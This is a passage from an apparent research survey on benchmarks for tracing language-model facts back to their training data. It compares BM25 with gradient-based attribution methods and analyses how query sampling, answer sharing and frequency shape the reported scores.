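The FakeWiki results don't show whether BM25 or gradient methods are better, because Li and colleagues tested neither. Their word-matching method, MinHash, found a correct source at most 0.1% of the time on the two largest models. MinHash estimates how much of two texts' combined wording they share, which is tiny when one is a short answer and the other a whole article. BM25 avoids this problem because it matches only the query's words.

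### Cardinality and answer sharing

None of these benchmarks varies cardinality or answer sharing alone. FTRACE-SYNTH makes both nearly uniform. DATE-LM has answers that many subjects share, but it doesn't compare different degrees of sharing. CATT goes from one answer per function to two answers for all the rules, but it also changes the whole task.

CATT could test answer sharing with little extra work. Its documents first give each function's value as an ordinary number, which Yu and colleagues then replace with an invented name. At this step, they could make three versions in which 50 functions have 50, ten or two different values between them, and leave the rest of the text identical. The functions' names would be equally rare in all three versions, and each function would have the same number of documents of the same length. BM25's results should barely change, because it can still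 find the right documents by the functions' names. If the rules are hard because of answer sharing, the recall of gradient methods should fall as the number of values falls.

A test of cardinality would need a relation that allows several answers, such as the colours an invented product comes in. Half of a product's documents could name one colour and half another. Researchers could score each method twice on the same rankings, once counting as correct only the documents that name the queried colour and once counting all documents about the product. The difference between the two scores would show how much the labelling rule affects each method.

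## How sampling rules can change which method wins

Popularity, shared answers and cardinality can each favour one method on some facts and another method on others. Their effect on the overall scores depends on how many facts of each kind a benchmark contains, which depends on how its builders sampled the queries.

Suppose the queries fall into groups, such as rare and popular facts. If a method $m$ has an average score of $s_{m,g}$ on group $g$, and that group makes up a share $w_g$ of the queries, the method's overall score is

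$$S_m=\sum_g w_g\,s_{m,g},\qquad \sum_g w_g=1$$

The sampling rule sets the weights $w_g$. This holds for any measure that averages over queries, including MRR.

### A worked reversal

In this invented example, a lexical method scores 0.80 on rare facts and 0.50 on popular ones, while a gradient method scores 0.55 and 0.65. With 70% rare facts, the lexical method's overall score is $0.7\times0.80+0.3\times0.50=0.71$.

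| Share of rare facts | Lexical method | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 37.5% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.62 |

To find the mix at which they tie, let $r$ be the share of rare facts and set the two scores equal:

$$0.80r+0.50(1-r)=0.55r+0.65(1-r)$$

This simplifies to $0.25r=0.15(1-r)$, so $r=0.375$. The lexical method leads by 0.25 on rare facts and trails by 0.15 on popular ones, so the two methods tie when rare facts make up 37.5% of the queries. The lexical method wins when the share of rare facts is higher.

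Sampling can reverse the ranking of two methods only if each method leads on at least one group of facts. The published splits of real results don't show this pattern. Chang and colleagues split their T-REx results by whether the model answers correctly. BM25 leads TrackStar by 0.233 on the facts the model gets right and by 0.214 on those it gets wrong, so no mix of the two groups would put TrackStar ahead. BM25 also leads TracIn by at least 13 points on both groups of facts that Akyürek and colleagues tested.

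A method with a large overall lead may still be behind on some group of facts. BM25's overall lead over TrackStar would be the same if TrackStar were 0.10 ahead on the 1,415 facts with more than 10,000 co-mentions and BM25 were 0.34 ahead on the other 4,000. TrackStar would then win on a benchmark made only of very frequent facts. This remains possible because nobody has published BM25's scores by frequency.

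### How Chang and colleagues chose their facts

Chang and colleagues removed facts with several answers, which left 1.2 million, and then sampled 5,415 of those using four rules. Each rule controls one source of distortion but makes the sample less representative in some other way.

| Rule | What it controls | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 facts from each of six frequency groups | popularity | the mix no longer matches the full set |
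| At most 25 facts with the same relation and answer in each group | shared answers within a relation | common answers are underrepresented |
| At most 100 facts per answer and 100 per relation | answers shared across relations, and very large relations | small relations get extra weight |
| At most 100 facts per group that all three models get wrong | facts that none of the models learned | the sample depends on the models |

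The frequency rule changes the mix of facts the most. The five lower-frequency groups each supply 1,000 facts, or 18.5% of the sample. The highest-frequency group supplies only 415, or 7.7%, because Chang and colleagues found no more that met their rules. If those 415 were the only facts of that frequency in the full set, a random sample of 5,415 would contain about two of them. The limits on answers and relations may have excluded others, so a random sample could contain more. The lowest group starts at one co-mention, so the sample leaves out facts whose subject and object never appear together in C4.

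Frequency groups can still differ in other ways after they are balanced. The most frequent facts may come mainly from a few relations, such as which country a large city is in. Differences in results between the groups could then be due to the relations rather than to frequency.

The rules on answers limit the number of facts with the same answer rather than their share. A relation that contributes 100 facts can still have 25 with the same answer, or more if the facts come from several frequency groups. In an average LAMA relation, the most common answer covers 22% of the facts, so the TrackStar set isn't necessarily more even. The description also doesn't make clear whether the limits of 100 apply to the whole sample or to each frequency group. "English" can be the answer to at most 1.8% of the queries if they apply to the whole sample, but up to 11% if they apply to each group.

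The last rule presumably keeps the sample from filling up with facts the models haven't learned. Together with the frequency rule, it makes the sample much easier than the full set. The 8-billion-parameter model answers 71% of the sampled facts correctly, compared with 32.4% of all the facts.

The sampling rule also makes the largest model's errors in the sample unusual. The rule allows at most 600 facts that all three models get wrong, but the largest model gets 1,592 wrong, so at least 992 of its errors are on facts that at least one smaller model got right. Such facts probably make up a much smaller share of its errors on the full set, since larger models usually know most of what smaller ones do.

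### Reweighting the TrackStar results

Because the scores are split by correctness, we can estimate them for a sample in which the model gets the same share of facts right as in the full set. The estimate weights the facts the model gets right at 32.4% and those it gets wrong at 67.6%. Tail-patch scores, which measure the effect of one more training step, are in percentage points.

| Measure | As published | Reweighted |
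|---|---|---|
| MRR, BM25 | 0.592 | 0.592 |
| MRR, TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.372 |
| Tail-patch, BM25 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Tail-patch, labelled sentences | 0.52 | about 0.8 |
| Tail-patch, TrackStar | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Reweighting barely changes the MRR scores and keeps the methods in the same order on both measures. But TrackStar's sentences have 1.7 times the effect of the labelled sentences in the published results and only about 1.4 times after reweighting, so the gap between labels and influence comes partly from the sample.

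This estimate is rough because it assumes that the sampled errors represent all of the model's errors, which they probably don't. Facts that no model has learned might behave quite differently from facts that a smaller model has learned.

### The facts behind the published scores

*FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that sorts training texts into clusters by topic, finds the clusters that match a query, and asks a large language model whether each text in them supports the query. The researchers tested it on 100 queries drawn at random from all those in FTRACE-TREX, whether or not their model had learned the facts. The other tests on this dataset used only facts that a model had learned or could answer reliably.

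| Source | Facts | Candidates | BM25's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | three random draws of 200 facts that mT5-base learned in fine-tuning | labelled proponents plus up to 300 distractors per query | MRR 0.776 |
| Park and colleagues | facts that mT5-small got right only after fine-tuning | same design | MRR 0.77 |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 random queries | 10,000 examples | F1 0.40 |
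| *DATE-LM* | up to 285 facts with ten supporting examples each | 6,708 examples | MRR 0.680 to 0.850 |
| Chang and colleagues | 5,415 facts, balanced by frequency | 19.6 million sentences or 365 million passages | MRR 0.592 or 0.687 |
| Yu and colleagues | 50 facts that mT5-small learned in fine-tuning and already answered correctly halfway through | 1.56 million examples | 76% of the labelled proponents among the 11,522 examples removed |

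The 50 facts in the last row come from 8,437 that the model learned in fine-tuning. The model also had to know them already halfway through training, which favours facts that it learned early, and those tend to be frequent. This may be one reason why these 50 facts have so many labelled proponents.

BM25's F1 of 0.40 looks poor beside the MRR scores, but F1 measures something else. Chen and colleagues took the top $k$ results of each ranking method and reported the value of $k$ with the best F1, apparently using the same $k$ for every query. If a query has $P$ labelled proponents and the top $k$ results include $h$ of them, then

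$$F_1=\frac{2h}{k+P}$$

When a method returns $k=10$ texts per query, even a perfect ranking gets an F1 of only 0.46 on a query with three proponents and 0.22 on a query with 83. Chen and colleagues' own method, which had an F1 of 0.72, can return a different number of texts for each query, so it doesn't have this limit. Some of its lead over BM25 may therefore come from the uneven number of proponents per query.

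TracIn's F1 was only 0.02 in the same test. The random sample may have lowered it by including facts that the model never learned, since no training example taught the model those facts. If Chen and colleagues' model was about as accurate as Akyürek and colleagues' fine-tuned model, it would have got roughly half of the 100 queries wrong. But TrackStar did slightly better on facts that its model got wrong, so unlearned facts don't always lower a gradient method's score. The F1 measure and the larger pool could also explain TracIn's low score.

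### Why sampling can't be isolated as the cause

Although BM25 doesn't use the language model, its scores aren't a reliable way to compare how hard samples are, because they can change even when the sample stays the same. On the same 5,415 facts, BM25 scored higher on C4 than on the T-REx sentences. When Chang and colleagues reworded the query templates, its T-REx score rose from 0.592 to 0.617 with one version and 0.603 with the other.

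The tests also differ in the number of supporting documents per fact, the kinds of distractors, the labelling rules and the version of BM25. Chang and colleagues used a version based on the search library Lucene, while Yu and colleagues used a variant called BM25+ on FTRACE-TREX. Any of these differences could raise or lower the score.

Two comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of sampling, and they suggest different conclusions. In the first, Akyürek and colleagues and Park and colleagues used the same kind of shortlist but selected their facts with different models and slightly different rules. BM25 scored about 0.77 in both tests, which suggests that choosing facts based on a model's performance on them has little effect on BM25's score.

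In the *DATE-LM* rerun of the FTRACE data, however, BM25's score ranged from 0.680 to 0.850 across the three models, probably because each model had its own set of queries. *DATE-LM* doesn't report how many queries it scored for each model, which affects how easily chance could explain the difference of 0.17. If each score covers close to 285 queries, chance is an unlikely explanation, because two random samples of that size would differ by more than about 0.07 at most one time in twenty. With 50 queries each, that threshold would be about 0.16, only just below the observed difference.

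Testing the effect of sampling rules directly would take little compute. Researchers could run BM25 once on all 31,479 queries in FTRACE-TREX, save the results, and apply each paper's selection rule to them. The candidates, labels and wording would stay the same, so any change in the score would come from the sample. Rules based on what a model knows would also require the model's answers before and after fine-tuning, but not its gradients.

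### A reporting scheme

Every benchmark has to give some weight to each kind of fact, and no choice of weights suits every purpose. A person checking claims about obscure people needs a different mix from someone studying how models learn common facts. Benchmark builders could let readers choose their own mix by reporting scores for each kind of fact:

- **Cardinality:** queries with one, two, or more listed answers. On the TrackStar set, every query would be in the first group.
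- **Frequency:** queries grouped by the number of training documents that mention both entities, with each group covering a tenfold range.
- **Answer sharing:** queries grouped by how many others in the same relation have the same answer.

Scores for each property separately can mislead if the properties are correlated. For example, popular facts may have common answers more often than obscure facts do. A table that splits facts by both frequency and answer sharing would show whether one accounts for the apparent effect of the other. Splitting by all three properties would leave many groups too small to be useful. Three groups for cardinality, six for frequency and three for answer sharing would make 54 combinations. Even a sample of 5,415 facts would average only about 100 per combination, and some combinations would be nearly empty.

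Each group also needs two baselines: the expected score of a random ranking and the score of an answer-matching method such as Random-Target. Both vary between kinds of fact, so a single value of each for the whole benchmark wouldn't be enough.

Overall scores would still be useful as a summary, but a benchmark should report more than one. One score could weight every fact equally, and another every relation. If the same method leads under both, and in every group, readers can be fairly confident that the sampling rule didn't determine which method won. If the lead changes between two groups, the benchmark could report the mix of those groups at which the methods tie, as in the example above.

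### Uncertainty intervals over relations and answers

Chang and colleagues report no uncertainty intervals for their scores. The usual way to calculate one treats each query as an independent piece of evidence, but queries from the same relation use the same template and often have similar supporting sentences. If a method handles one of them badly, it will probably handle others badly too. For relations of equal size, the effective number of queries is roughly

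$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(\bar m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of queries, $\bar m$ is the average number per relation, and $\rho$ measures how similar the scores within a relation are, from 0 (no more alike than any other scores) to 1 (identical). The TrackStar set has 5,415 queries over 97 relations, or about 56 per relation. If $\rho$ were 0.05, a modest value chosen for illustration, these queries would provide as much information as about 1,450 independent ones, and the correct interval would be almost twice as wide as the usual one.

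Researchers can avoid estimating $\rho$ by resampling whole relations. They would draw 97 relations at random from the 97, allowing repeats, include all the queries from each relation drawn, and calculate the difference between two methods' scores. They would repeat this a few thousand times and take the interval that contains the middle 95% of the differences. The same procedure works with answers instead of relations. Reporting the wider of the two intervals would be safer.

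These intervals would be unreliable on small benchmarks. The *DATE-LM* test with altered answers has only 20 answer entities, and Pythia 1B gave the planted answer to about 25 queries. A single unusual entity could greatly affect the result.

Intervals over relations wouldn't cover uncertainty about the wording, because each relation has only one template. In Chang and colleagues' results, the embedding model Gecko leads BM25 by 0.028 with the original templates, but BM25 leads by 0.024 with each of the two reworded sets. TrackStar comes last with all three sets, and neither clustering by relation nor rewording is likely to explain how far it trails the other two methods.

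### Reanalysing the TrackStar results

Chang and colleagues say they have released their prompts, model outputs and a tool for viewing the C4 passages that TrackStar retrieved. If the release matches this description, researchers could do part of the reanalysis without training a model. They could identify each prompt's relation from its template and count how many queries share each answer. If the release doesn't include the frequency counts, they could recount the matching passages in C4.

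Researchers could then use an entailment model to label the passages TrackStar retrieves, and measure how often it finds a supporting one for each relation, answer and frequency group. To find out which method wins in each group, they would also have to run BM25 on all 365 million passages and label its results, because Chang and colleagues describe releasing only TrackStar's retrievals. This would still take much less computation than calculating the gradients again.

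It isn't clear whether anyone has broken down the existing tests. Yu and colleagues and *DATE-LM* both discuss the TrackStar results, but they introduce new tests instead.

FTRACE-TREX may be an easier place to start, because its queries, training examples and labels are public and the pool is much smaller. Yu and colleagues have already used several gradient methods to rank all 1.56 million examples for 50 of its facts. Fifty facts are too few to split by relation or frequency, so the main work would be extending those rankings to a few thousand more facts.
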